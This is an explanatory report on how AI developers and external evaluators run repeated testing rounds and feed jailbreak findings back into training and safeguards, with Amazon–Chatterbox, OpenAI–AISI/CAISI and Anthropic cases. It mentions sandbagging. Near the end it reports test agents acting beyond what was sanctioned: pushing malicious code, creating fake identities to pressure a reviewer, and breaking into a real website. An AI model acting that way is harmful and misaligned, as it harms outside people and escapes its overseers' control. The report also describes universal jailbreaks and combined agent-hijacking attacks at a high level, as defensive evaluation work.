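# Joint testing cycles between AI developers and external evaluators, and how findings feed back into training

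## What a joint testing cycle is and the terms needed to follow one

A joint testing cycle is an arrangement between an organisation that trains an AI model (the developer) and an outside organisation that tests the model with its own methods (the external evaluator). The evaluator tests the model while the developer is still building it. Staff from both sides discuss the results, the developer changes the model or the protections around it, and the evaluator tests again.

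Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, until recently, external evaluations often took place on the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. A developer that learns of a weakness this late must either delay the launch or patch the model in a hurry. This is now changing. In *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training*, Constantin (2026) reported in September that OpenAI would open its models to external evaluators before the launch stage. Anthropic has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, access close to that of its own employees, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

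### One round, step by step

Suppose a developer is some weeks into training a chat model. It saves the current version, known as a checkpoint, and releases it internally. The evaluator sends the checkpoint a few thousand test messages, many of them written to draw out answers that the model's rules forbid. A judge, which may be another AI model or a person, marks whether each answer broke the rules. The two staffs then analyse the results together at a scheduled meeting called a sync. They might find that the checkpoint reliably refuses dangerous chemistry questions when a user asks outright, but much less reliably late in a long conversation. Long conversations about chemistry are then a risk area, meaning a kind of request or conversation in which the model fails more often than is acceptable. The developer's training staff prepare new training data for it, or change the reward that steers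 the training. The round ends when the evaluator runs the tests again on the next checkpoint and both sides learn whether the failure has become rarer and whether anything else has got worse as a result.

Amazon and the testing firm Chatterbox Labs worked in roughly this way on Amazon's Nova 2 models. In *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues describe an "evaluation loop" with three steps: run the evaluation software after every major checkpoint, jointly analyse the model's strengths and weaknesses, and pass high-level findings to the training team's technical leads, whose team acts on them. Retesting isn't a separate step because the evaluation runs again at each new checkpoint.

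Deciding how early to start testing involves a trade-off. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes what testers can learn at each stage from red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. Tests on a model with no safety measures can inform the earliest rounds of post-training, the later part of training in which the developer shapes how the model behaves. But such a model differs greatly from the eventual product, and the findings may be obsolete by the time the product exists. Testing a released model shows its full safety profile, but by then users already have access to it. Repeating the cycle reduces the trade-off because the evaluator can start early and correct outdated findings by testing later checkpoints.

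### How the developer changes what the model does

Safety training is the part of training that teaches a model which requests to refuse and how to answer sensitive ones. It usually takes one or more of three forms.

In supervised fine-tuning, people or other models write good answers to a set of prompts, and training makes the model more likely to produce those answers. The written answer would be a refusal if the prompt asked for help poisoning someone, and first-aid advice if it asked what to do after a child swallows bleach.

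Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. This suits cases where both answers are passable but one is better, such as a curt refusal and a reply that declines the dangerous part of a question and answers the rest.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from ones supplied in advance. A scoring system gives each answer a number, called the reward, and training shifts the model towards answers that score well. The scoring system may apply written rules, or it may be a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which answers people prefer.

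A finding can therefore enter training as new example answers, new pairs or a changed reward. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and instead change a safeguard, which is a protection around the model, such as a classifier that blocks harmful inputs or outputs. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing OpenAI's DALL-E image generators found a class of wordings that got past the defences against sexually explicit images, and that OpenAI strengthened those defences before it deployed the system.

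### What the tests measure

Much of the testing uses jailbreaks, which are inputs written to make a model break its safety rules. A single-turn test has one message and one answer, while a multi-turn test is a conversation of many messages. A model has multi-turn safety if it follows its rules throughout the conversation. The single-turn format influenced much early work. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), many evaluations used to treat models like chatbots, prompting them as a user asking a question would.

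The usual score is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{adversarial attempts that produce a rule-breaking answer}}{\text{all adversarial attempts}} \times 100\%$$

In an invented example, an evaluator writes 100 harmful requests and words each one four ways, making 400 attempts. The judge marks 48 answers as rule-breaking, so the attack success rate (ASR) is 48/400, or 12%. If the developer then changes the training and the next checkpoint gives 20 rule-breaking answers to the same 400 attempts, the ASR falls to 5%.

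One thing that can distort this fraction is the choice of what to count. If the 48 failures in the example fall on 30 of the 100 requests, then 30% of the requests succeeded in at least one wording. From the same answers, an evaluator who counts requests will report 30%, and one who counts each wording separately will report 12%. The higher figure is more relevant to an attacker who has time to retry.

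The judge is the other source of error. Suppose the true rate of rule-breaking is 12%, and the judge misclassifies 5% of the answers that break the rules and 5% of those that don't. It will then flag 0.95 × 12% + 0.05 × 88%, or 15.8% of all answers. For a much safer model with a true rate of 1%, the same judge will flag 5.9%, and most of those answers will be harmless. A judge that was accurate enough for the first rounds can therefore be too inaccurate for later ones, as the model improves.

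A model that refuses every request scores a perfect 0% on ASR, so developers have to watch for over-refusal too, which means refusing harmless requests (Amazon's papers also call it over-deflection). Red Hat, the software company that now owns Chatterbox Labs, gives the example of a model that should decline to explain how to make illegal weapons but still answer academic questions about chemistry or historical military technology. It is hard to tell from ASR alone whether a model has got better at distinguishing such requests.

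If the training staff in the example saw the 400 attempts, they could train the model to refuse exactly those and leave it as weak as before against everything else. This is called overfitting to the test, which means improving on the test without improving equally on what it is meant to measure. The standard defence is a held-out test set, whose items are kept from everyone who trains the model. The evaluator describes the kind of failure but withholds the prompts, as Chatterbox Labs did with Amazon.

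### Four conditions, and what they exclude

Testing counts as a joint testing cycle when it meets four conditions: the tester belongs to an organisation outside the developer, there is more than one round of testing, there is a way for findings to reach people who can change the model or its safeguards, and the tester checks the changed version.

An outside evaluator does not have to be independent of the developer. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a spectrum from first-party evaluation (in-house) through second-party (contracted) to third-party (independent), and a contracted evaluator is enough for a joint cycle. Contracts differ in how much freedom they give the evaluator. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies of early audits which found that many "external" assessments were hybrids, in which the developer chose the assessor, paid for the work, defined its scope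 and in some cases could veto the publication of bad results. OpenAI's published terms fall somewhere between these hybrids and independent evaluation. According to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), the company offers to pay all its assessors and never ties payment to results, but it reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy.

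A one-off test by an outside evaluator before release may well lead to a fix, but no outsider then tests the fix. The public has only the developer's word that it worked, and the original result soon goes out of date in any case. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes testing at intervals throughout a model's life as the more sophisticated approach, with new tests when a model outperforms the previous best or when the developer changes the system significantly.

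Bug bounties pay outsiders who report flaws. Reports arrive whenever someone finds a flaw, and the finder is not routinely invited to analyse results with the developer or test the repair. Many bounties also target flaws outside the model's answers. OpenAI (2025), for example, lists its bounty programme alongside penetration testing as a way to protect training environments and algorithmic secrets.

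An audit is harder to distinguish from a joint testing cycle, because it can also recur and end in recommendations. A joint cycle is mainly meant to improve the model, while an audit is mainly meant to give outsiders a conclusion they can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a frontier AI audit as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. The audit covers the whole organisation, including its governance and information security. Under the paper's scheme, the company may correct factual errors but must not influence the conclusions.

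### OpenAI's three forms of outside work

OpenAI sorts its own work with outside assessors into three forms, and the four conditions help to place them.

In independent evaluations, outside teams use their own methods to assess a particular capability or risk. For GPT-5, the subjects included long autonomous tasks, deception and offensive cybersecurity. OpenAI gave the teams early checkpoints, and the cybersecurity and biology teams tested versions with and without safety measures. Several organisations could also read the model's written reasoning, which helped them spot sandbagging, where a model hides its abilities because it detects a test.

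In a methodology review, the assessors examine the developer's tests instead of running their own. OpenAI used this approach for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI had retrained the model for harmful uses to estimate the worst that a malicious actor could achieve. Few organisations outside the large developers could repeat that experiment. Over several weeks, assessors studied the method and results and made recommendations. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and explained why it had not adopted the rest.

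The remaining form is expert probing, in which specialists try a model on realistic tasks from their own field and report their judgements in a structured survey. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave biology experts a version that answers any request, including harmful ones, and asked them to score how much it would help someone like themselves compared with a novice.

All three forms involve outsiders, but none requires a retest. Findings from the gpt-oss review led OpenAI to change its procedure for estimating risk, but the review was not aimed at changing the model's refusals. Independent evaluation comes closest to a joint cycle, and becomes one once OpenAI acts on the findings and the same evaluator tests the next checkpoint.

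The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, classifies outside assessments by function. Assessments can confirm a developer's own work, test its safety claims by different methods (which the Forum calls robustness), or supplement its staff with skill and capacity. An evaluator in a joint cycle does the last two, attacking the model with its own methods while also working as an extension of the developer's safety team. These roles conflict only when someone asks the evaluator to judge the finished model.

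### Two borderline cases

An outside test whose report reaches the developer only after release is a one-off if nothing follows it, but it can become part of a cycle because none of the four conditions depends on the release date. Developers keep updating models after launch and training successors to them. If the developer uses the report to change the next version and the same tester then examines that version, the two have completed a round, though a slow one that left users exposed in the meantime. When findings are published is a separate question. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors give developers time to fix findings before they are made public. This lets developers act on the findings, but the process is a cycle only if the assessor also tests the fix.

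The other case is a red team inside the developer's company, with its own managers and a test set that it hides from the training staff. This falls outside the definition of a joint cycle because the same company employs the testers and the trainers, and can reassign the testers or shelve their results without anyone outside knowing. An external evaluator under a strict contract may have little more freedom to publish, but it has its own staff and methods, and a reputation to lose with other clients. An internal team can still test every checkpoint, report what it finds and retest, and it may improve the model as much as an outsider would. Ahmad and colleagues recommend internal teams where intellectual property or legal considerations make external testing impractical. The Frontier Model Forum would count internal assessors as a source of open-ended assessment if they are sufficiently independent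 of the teams that run the developer's own tests.

The more closely a developer uses a test to guide training, the more the test can help improve the model, because the developer learns where the model fails and can train against those failures. But a good score on that test also becomes weaker evidence of safety, because the developer has shaped the model in response to it.

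## The cycle that Amazon and Chatterbox Labs ran on the Nova 2 models

Amazon and Chatterbox Labs tried to use a test to guide training while keeping the test valid as evidence, mainly by hiding its prompts from everyone at Amazon. The cycle covered four Nova 2 models: Lite and Pro, which answer in text; Omni, which also produces images; and Sonic, which holds spoken conversations.

Chatterbox Labs was then a small independent company. SiliconANGLE's *Red Hat acquires AI security startup Chatterbox Labs* (2025) puts its total funding since its launch in 2011 at under $1 million. Its product, AIMI (AI Model Insights), automatically sends adversarial prompts to a model and scores the answers. Chatterbox had already tested the first Nova models. Its *Anthropic & Amazon lead the way in AI safety for frontier models* (2024) gives results for them and their competitors in eight categories of harm,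 including fraud, self-harm and malware. Every model except those from Amazon and Anthropic failed all eight categories. Amazon then brought Chatterbox into the training of Nova 2 to strengthen the models further.

### Testing inside Amazon's network

In their short report on the project, Dupuy and colleagues describe sharing a model under development with an outside company as tedious or even unfeasible, because capacity is limited or access restricted. Amazon avoided this problem by running Chatterbox's software, AIMI, on its own network. AIMI comes as a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run, so a customer can install it close to the model. The model could stay at Amazon, and testing could start soon after each checkpoint became available internally.

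*Integrating Safety Testing into GenAI Development*, a poster by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues about the same project, describes separate testing and training teams. The testing team combined staff from Amazon's Nova group and from Chatterbox. It gave Amazon's training team high-level findings that covered each version's overall performance and described the jailbreak techniques in the test. Nobody at Amazon received the test prompts, not even the Amazon members of the testing team, who could help analyse a version's weaknesses without them.

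The separation only partly prevents overfitting to the test, because a training team that knows which techniques work can still write its own prompts in the same style. Amazon takes a similar precaution when it measures ability. When it announced its newer Ergo model in December 2026, it reported scores on tasks from its own businesses whose data it had kept out of training (Amazon, 2026).

In their short report, Dupuy and colleagues do not describe what kept Amazon's staff from seeing AIMI's prompts in logs. AIMI sent the prompts to an Amazon model on Amazon's network, where a developer could ordinarily log every message. They also credit the partnership with a "direct flow into training workstreams", which is hard to reconcile with a rule that only high-level findings reach the training team. The phrase probably refers to scores and summaries, not prompts.

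The pace of the cycle is uncertain too. According to the poster, the Amazon and Chatterbox staff met "bi-weekly", which can mean twice a week or once every two weeks. If they met twice a week, they could discuss a weakness within days of finding it, perhaps during the same training run, but if they met once a fortnight, the training team might have built another version before anyone had analysed the last. The short report mentions only "periodic" syncs, and neither document gives the length of the project or the number of versions tested. The poster compares an earlier, an intermediate and a later version, so there were at least three.

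### What was different from the Nova Premier tests

Amazon had previously used outside testers in a more conventional way, commissioning two safety evaluations of Nova Premier, its previous flagship model, once the final model was ready. Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* reports the results.

The first tester, PRISM Eval, used software that makes increasingly sophisticated attempts to draw out a harmful answer and counts how many it needs, so a higher count means a more resistant model. On average, it needed 43 attempts for Nova Premier, 52 for the older Nova Pro, 37.7 for Claude 3.5 (the second version), and fewer than 12 for the other models in the comparison. The second tester, ActiveFence, worked by hand and flagged 12.0% of Nova Premier's answers, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 22.4% for GPT-4.1 on the same prompts.

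PRISM Eval also kept its prompts from the developers, and ActiveFence, now called Alice, describes its own evaluation as blind. So Amazon was already using hidden prompts before Nova 2. The Nova 2 cycle differed in its timing and in how findings fed back into training. PRISM Eval and ActiveFence measured a finished model, and their results served mainly to compare it with competitors. Amazon called them a "point-in-time snapshot" and described no resulting fix or retest.

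Amazon says that third parties also attacked Nova Premier during development, and *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* describes how METR and Nemesys Insights reviewed Amazon's own tests for extreme risks. But a test of the final model can't show when a weakness arose. PRISM Eval found that its attacks succeeded sooner against Nova Premier than against Nova Pro, the less capable model. If PRISM Eval's software had been run on each checkpoint of Nova Premier, Amazon could have seen whether resistance fell gradually or dropped after one change to the training.

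### Safety did not rise steadily with coding ability

Chatterbox's repeated tests of Nova 2 could show this kind of movement. To make a model better at coding, a developer typically collects more coding data or runs reinforcement learning on coding tasks. Dupuy and colleagues found that safety responded less predictably, and that more data did not necessarily improve defence proportionally. Their poster plots successive versions' scores on SWE-Bench, a test of software engineering, against their ASR on one Chatterbox evaluation. The later version did better than the earlier checkpoint, but an intermediate version, v2, had a slightly lower ASR than the later one.

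They give two reasons. First, the training data included "boundary data" to prevent over-refusal. Such data would pair helpful answers with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Second, a model has to refuse jailbreaks while still following instructions, and many jailbreaks are phrased as instructions.

A model can therefore improve overall even if its ASR rises. Suppose that 3% of jailbreaks work on v2, but it refuses 20% of ordinary chemistry homework. After training on boundary data, the next version refuses only 2% of the homework, but 5% of jailbreaks work on it. Many developers would choose the newer version. Readers would need each version's over-refusal rate and ASR to know whether Amazon faced a choice like this, and the poster's text includes neither.

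A slight difference could also be due to chance. If a model's true ASR is 5% and a test makes 400 independent attempts, the measured ASR will typically be off by about a percentage point. The poster's text doesn't give the number of attempts either. Its heading on this finding, that safety and other abilities "may evolve in opposite directions", is therefore rather strong for the result. The short report's more modest claim, that steady improvement in safety "is not guaranteed", fits the evidence better. It is also enough to justify testing more than once, since a developer who assumes that the latest checkpoint is the safest may release one that is less safe than an earlier one.

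### Two versions with the same average and different weaknesses

The two latest versions of the model had similar average ASR, but they failed on different attack techniques. Dupuy and colleagues conclude that a good average does not mean that a model has improved against every technique.

| | Technique 1 | Technique 2 | Technique 3 | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
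| Version B | 2% | 3% | 25% | 10% |

An attacker who picks a technique at random will do equally well against either version. One who knows that version B is weak against technique 3 will succeed a quarter of the time. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, three attempts with that technique will break version B at least once in 58% of cases (1 − 0.75³), compared with 27% for three attempts against version A (1 − 0.9³). The attacker who knows the weakness is more realistic, since people share jailbreaks that work.

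The average also depends on how the evaluator mixes the techniques. If half the attempts used technique 3 and a quarter used each of the other two, version B's average would rise to 13.75%, while version A's would stay at 10%. A developer who saw only the averages might judge B to be worse than A or equal to it, depending on the mix the evaluator chose.

Version B may be easier for the training team to repair, though, because its failures are concentrated in a single technique. The next batch of training data can target that technique, whereas version A needs small improvements across all of them. Dupuy and colleagues similarly recommend focused evaluation and tailored fixes in the final phases of development. This requires the testing team to report results for each technique, which it can do without revealing any prompts.

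### Escalating and combining attacks

AIMI begins with a fixed set of adversarial prompts, which allows a fair comparison between models. It can then modify a prompt step by step until the model breaks its rules or AIMI runs out of modifications. Dupuy and colleagues call this progressive attack escalation. AIMI can also combine several techniques in one prompt. On the Nova models, this exposed combinations with a higher ASR, so a model's resistance to separate techniques did not reliably predict its resistance to combinations of them.

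Combining techniques makes a test grow quickly. Ten techniques give 45 pairs and 120 sets of three, which together with the ten single techniques make 175 different attacks. Applied to 100 harmful requests, that comes to 17,500 prompts, compared with 1,000 for the single techniques alone. Repeating a test of this size on every checkpoint is practical only if both the testing and the judging are automated.

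Escalation also changes the meaning of the score, because a request counts as a failure if any of its modified versions succeeds. If each modification has an independent 2% chance of success, fifty of them will break the model on about 64% of requests. An ASR from an escalating test therefore can't be compared with one from a single-attempt test, and a developer who switches between them partway through training will see a jump caused by the test rather than the model.

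The short report claims that escalation "guaranteed" that measured improvements translated into real-world robustness, but no finite test can guarantee this. When AIMI runs out of modifications, the model has withstood only those that AIMI's makers thought of, and a determined user may try something else. Red Hat makes a more careful claim in a blog post about the same work, saying that the method provides "stronger evidence" of robustness but that no testing regime can guarantee safety in every use.

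### The judge had to change with the model

As the Nova models developed, they began to give some kinds of answers that the judge did not assess well, so the team updated the judge to keep its accuracy above 95%. Dupuy and colleagues don't specify which kinds, but partial refusals could be one example. An early version might either refuse outright or comply, which a judge could easily tell apart, while a later version might decline the dangerous part of a request and answer the rest at length. A judge used to short refusals could mistake this for compliance.

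The 95% figure is hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the correct labels, how many answers they checked and whether the errors were mostly false alarms or missed violations.

An updated judge also complicates comparisons between versions. If the team scored v2 with the old judge and the later version with the new one, some of the difference in their ASR could come from the change of judge. A team can avoid this by saving the answers of earlier versions and rescoring them after each update. Dupuy and colleagues do not say whether they did this, which matters for their first finding because it rests on a slight difference between two versions.

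### How far the record supports the claims

Three documents describe the project, and none is a full research paper. In the short report, the section on uneven strengths contains only a question, apparently from one author to another, about whether the data include an example. The passage on updating the judge and one on infrastructure both stop mid-sentence. The poster completes the first two points, but it presents its results in charts and its text contains no ASR values.

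The poster lists a Trusted AI Symposium as its venue. This was probably Amazon's *Trusted AI Symposium 2026*, whose page describes a one-day, invitation-only event in New York in January 2026. The Amazon team behind the Nova models hosted it, asked for abstracts of one or two pages and gave priority to work that discussed or used Nova. Submissions were non-archival, meaning they did not count as formal publications. Acceptance there is little indication of whether independent reviewers would have found the evidence convincing.

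The third document is a blog post by Red Hat, which announced on 16 December 2025 that it had bought Chatterbox Labs. Red Hat markets AIMI as a source of "independent quantitative risk metrics" for companies that want to deploy AI, so it has a commercial reason to present the Amazon project as a success. Two members of Amazon's Nova Responsible AI team wrote the report and poster with Chatterbox's chief technology officer, Stuart Battersby, and its chief executive, Danny Coleman, and they also had reasons to present the project as a success. Their less flattering findings, that safety slipped between versions and that the judge fell behind the model, are more believable because neither company gained much by admitting them.

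Red Hat's post links to a "full paper", but the title it gives is almost identical to the poster's. No fuller version appears to have been published as of early December 2026.

The two accounts also differ on long conversations. Red Hat writes that the cycle led to "targeted improvements in refusal behavior and multi-turn conversation safety", but Dupuy and colleagues report no multi-turn result. They mention multi-turn conversations only at the end of their short report, as an area where Amazon hopes to benefit from new AIMI features. Red Hat's post also lists multi-turn conversations among its future work. Both accounts could be true if the team ran a few multi-turn tests and planned better ones. But Red Hat is the only source for the claimed improvement, and a separate test of Nova 2 Lite by the networking company Cisco is more direct evidence about multi-turn safety.

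The best evidence that the cycle helped is that, as Dupuy and colleagues report, the models also improved on Amazon's internal test sets, which were separate from Chatterbox's. This is some evidence that the models did not just overfit to Chatterbox's tests. Dupuy and colleagues do not state the size of the gain in the text, and they acknowledge that not all of it can be attributed to actions taken on AIMI's results.

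Amazon was also testing and improving the Nova 2 models in other ways at the same time. Its technical report describes internal red teams, an automated attack system extended to more languages and to images, and outside specialists whose feedback Amazon used throughout development. The report names Chatterbox only as one of five companies, along with PRISM Eval, Enkrypt AI, Gray Swan and Aymara, whose assessments served to "validate the robustness" of the finished safeguards. AWS's *Amazon Nova 2 Lite* (2025), a public summary of the model from Amazon's cloud division, describes a general process in which Amazon tests the model, improves either the model or the test sets, and repeats. Any of this work could have produced some of the gain. Amazon would have had to train two versions from the same checkpoint, one with the findings and one without, to isolate Chatterbox's contribution. Dupuy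 and colleagues report no such comparison.

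## Repeated rounds on safeguards with the US and UK government institutes

The Amazon and Chatterbox staff reported little about what Amazon changed after each finding. OpenAI and Anthropic have published more about the fixes they made after repeated testing by a British and an American government institute. Most of this work concerned safeguards around the models rather than the models' own refusals.

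### The two institutes

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that it has about 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. According to AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, its work with developers is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and help developers secure their systems.

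The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, and by October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. Even so, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, ExecutiveGov reported.

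Developers work with both institutes voluntarily. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model.

### OpenAI's rounds with AISI and CAISI

In May 2025 AISI began red-teaming OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work, which covered GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. AISI probed a prototype of the safeguards, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI probed it again. The two staffs met about once a week, as needed, and AISI's testers worked directly with OpenAI's technical teams. OpenAI also built special configurations for the next tests based on AISI's latest findings. The rounds continued through the release of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August.

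AISI was looking for universal jailbreaks. Davies, the head of AISI's red team, defines these in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* as jailbreaks that get past a model's safeguards and let a user carry out a harmful process that takes many exchanges with the model. This kind of search shows whether such an attack exists and how much work it took to find, but it doesn't produce an attack success rate.

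AISI's testing produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, roughly one a week, and OpenAI made three kinds of repair in response. It changed the product's set-up after AISI found configurations that let harmful material enter or leave without triggering moderation. It fixed how it implemented policy enforcement, presumably in cases where the rule was sound but the system applied it wrongly, though OpenAI gives no example. And it used focused training to improve particular aspects of its classifiers. AISI had also found universal jailbreaks against OpenAI's monitoring systems, and OpenAI used these as a test set to improve the monitors.

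Sorting the reports in this way is an important step in the round because more training will not help a classifier if a configuration error keeps harmful text from reaching it.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent in July 2025 was more like conventional security research. Its team had early access to the product, which helped them understand the design, and later attacked the released version. They found two new vulnerabilities but at first thought them useless to an attacker because of other protections. They then combined the vulnerabilities with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have taken control of the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI reported the problem immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

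CAISI might have judged both flaws harmless if it had assessed them separately, so combining attacks mattered here, as it had with the Nova models. But OpenAI doesn't mention a retest by CAISI, so this case shows a fast repair, not a complete round.

### Anthropic's successive classifiers

Anthropic gave both institutes several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, a safeguard that detects and blocks jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says that the institutes tested them on models such as Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and found vulnerabilities before and after deployment. During critical phases, the teams kept daily communication channels open so that testers could raise problems without waiting for a scheduled meeting.

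The testers found ways to mislead the early classifiers about the content they were screening, which Anthropic patched. They also found several ways to disguise harmful text, and Anthropic improved its detection and filtering to counter them. In response to one universal jailbreak, it "fundamentally" restructured the safeguard's architecture to address what it calls "the underlying vulnerability class", rather than blocking only that attack.

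The institutes also built software that refines attacks automatically. Shortly before Anthropic published its account in September 2025, the software turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, so the redesigned system, though stronger in one respect, was still breakable in others. Anthropic was still using the result to improve its safeguards when it published the account.

### Fixing one attack or a class of attacks

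An instance fix stops the attack that the evaluator reported, while a class fix removes the weakness behind it and so also stops related attacks that nobody has tried yet. Suppose a certain wording gets a harmful request past a classifier. The developer can block that request by adding the wording to the training data, which is an instance fix, or by finding and correcting the cause of the classifier's error, which is a class fix.

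A developer that replays the old attack therefore can't tell which repair it has made. Replaying is still worthwhile because a later change can make an old attack work again. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had done this kind of regression testing on known jailbreaks for GPT-6 Astra. But a pass shows only that the known attacks no longer work.

Variants that the developer hasn't seen are better evidence. Suppose an evaluator writes 60 variants of a successful attack, gives the developer 10 and keeps 50. After the repair, all 10 fail. If 40 of the other 50 still succeed, the developer has fixed only individual variants. If all 50 fail, the repair probably covers most of that class of attacks, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes that the 50 are a fair sample of the class, and nobody has a complete list to sample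 from.

A quick engineering fix, like the one for ChatGPT Agent, is not necessarily superficial. When engineers close a route by which content bypassed moderation, they stop every attack that depends on that route, whatever its wording, and they can often confirm this by inspecting the system. They can't check a retrained classifier this way because it has learned from examples, so only further tests can show how far it generalises.

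Anthropic's account is good evidence that its redesign was meant to fix a whole class of attacks, but the company reports no retest with unseen variants to show how much of that class the new architecture covers. OpenAI's test set of universal jailbreaks did provide a measurement, but OpenAI was also using those attacks to improve its monitors.

Later rounds on GPT-5.6 suggest that instance fixes remain common. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card (its report on the model's safety tests) by Penligent, a security company, AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the specific attacks, but AISI expected further red teaming to find similar ones. That expectation is stronger evidence of narrow fixes than the repeated jailbreaks are, because each jailbreak could have exploited a different weakness.

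### What deep access gave the testers

OpenAI gave AISI more access than an ordinary attacker has, who sees only whether the product answers or refuses. AISI received unreleased safeguards, OpenAI's internal policy on biological misuse, and versions of the company's models with certain guardrails removed. It could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse, and switch off individual protections. Anthropic supplied similar configurations, along with details of its safeguard architecture, a record of known vulnerabilities and its classifiers' scores.

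Switching protections off makes faults much easier to find. If a product has three layers of defence and each independently stops 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 gets through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), so a tester of the complete product will need about 1,000 attempts to see one failure. With two layers off, one attempt in ten succeeds, and the tester knows which layer failed.

The other kinds of access also save time. Testers can see from a classifier's score whether a blocked attempt came close, which they can't learn from a bare refusal. A monitor's written reasoning may show what the monitor got wrong. Anthropic found that models that don't refuse helped testers score harmful answers precisely and measure capabilities. Testers can compare a jailbroken model with one of these to check whether it is still competent or has merely stopped refusing.

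Anthropic says the documents it shares let testers concentrate on valuable targets instead of "searching blindly", but testers who start from the developer's own list of weak points may spend less time on places the developer has never considered. Anthropic's public bug bounties partly offset this by bringing in many people with different approaches.

### Why the results are harder to translate into risk

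If each of the three layers in the example fails 10% of the time, the whole system fails 0.1% of the time, provided the layers fail independently. An attack that fools one classifier may also fool another trained on similar data, and then the real rate will be much higher. Testers have to put the layers back and attack the whole system to measure it. OpenAI says AISI's end-to-end tests, which uncovered the configuration faults described above, were especially useful.

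AISI also faced no threat of a ban, because OpenAI had disabled its system for closing abusive accounts. Towards the end of the rounds, AISI needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal attack, and it set off many moderation flags while developing it. OpenAI infers that it would probably have detected a real attacker and eventually banned them. This is plausible, but AISI's tests could not confirm it because bans were switched off. For example, an attacker might spread the work over several accounts, and the defence would then depend on how well OpenAI links them.

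Giving testers deep access is most informative when they fail to break a safeguard, because outsiders with the same skill and time probably couldn't break it either. When the testers succeed, it's unclear how much longer an outsider would need. OpenAI acknowledges that some of AISI's findings would have been much harder to reach without the institute's access and expertise.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published in July by the research organisation FAR.AI, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had withstood every attack in its tests, with no universal jailbreak below an estimated cost of $14,000. AISI had broken GPT-5.6's safeguards in every round before launch. The two results are compatible because OpenAI had fixed the reported attacks before release, and the evaluators may have differed in skill, methods and access. FAR.AI's figure is more useful for judging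 the risk from a casual attacker, while AISI's results are more useful for judging the risk from a well-resourced group.

### When tests with lowered safeguards went wrong

Evaluators also lower safeguards to measure what a model can do, rather than what the safeguards allow. In the summer of 2026, two such tests affected people outside the test, and OpenAI (2026) described both in August.

In one of AISI's own tests, agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a piece of data. They had live internet access so that they could download tools, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project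 and created fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, because people were vigilant.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and contained the incident within about an hour. They relied on general monitoring because AISI had no real-time monitoring of the evaluation itself. Errors in some task prompts led the agent to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules, and nobody had told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable.

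The other case involved Irregular, a security company that tests OpenAI's models. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error connected them. A fictional target in the exercise happened to share its name with a real domain, and a model broke into the real website. Stricter rules about permission would have addressed only AISI's case, because AISI had granted internet access on purpose. Irregular needed a reliable check that the isolation worked.

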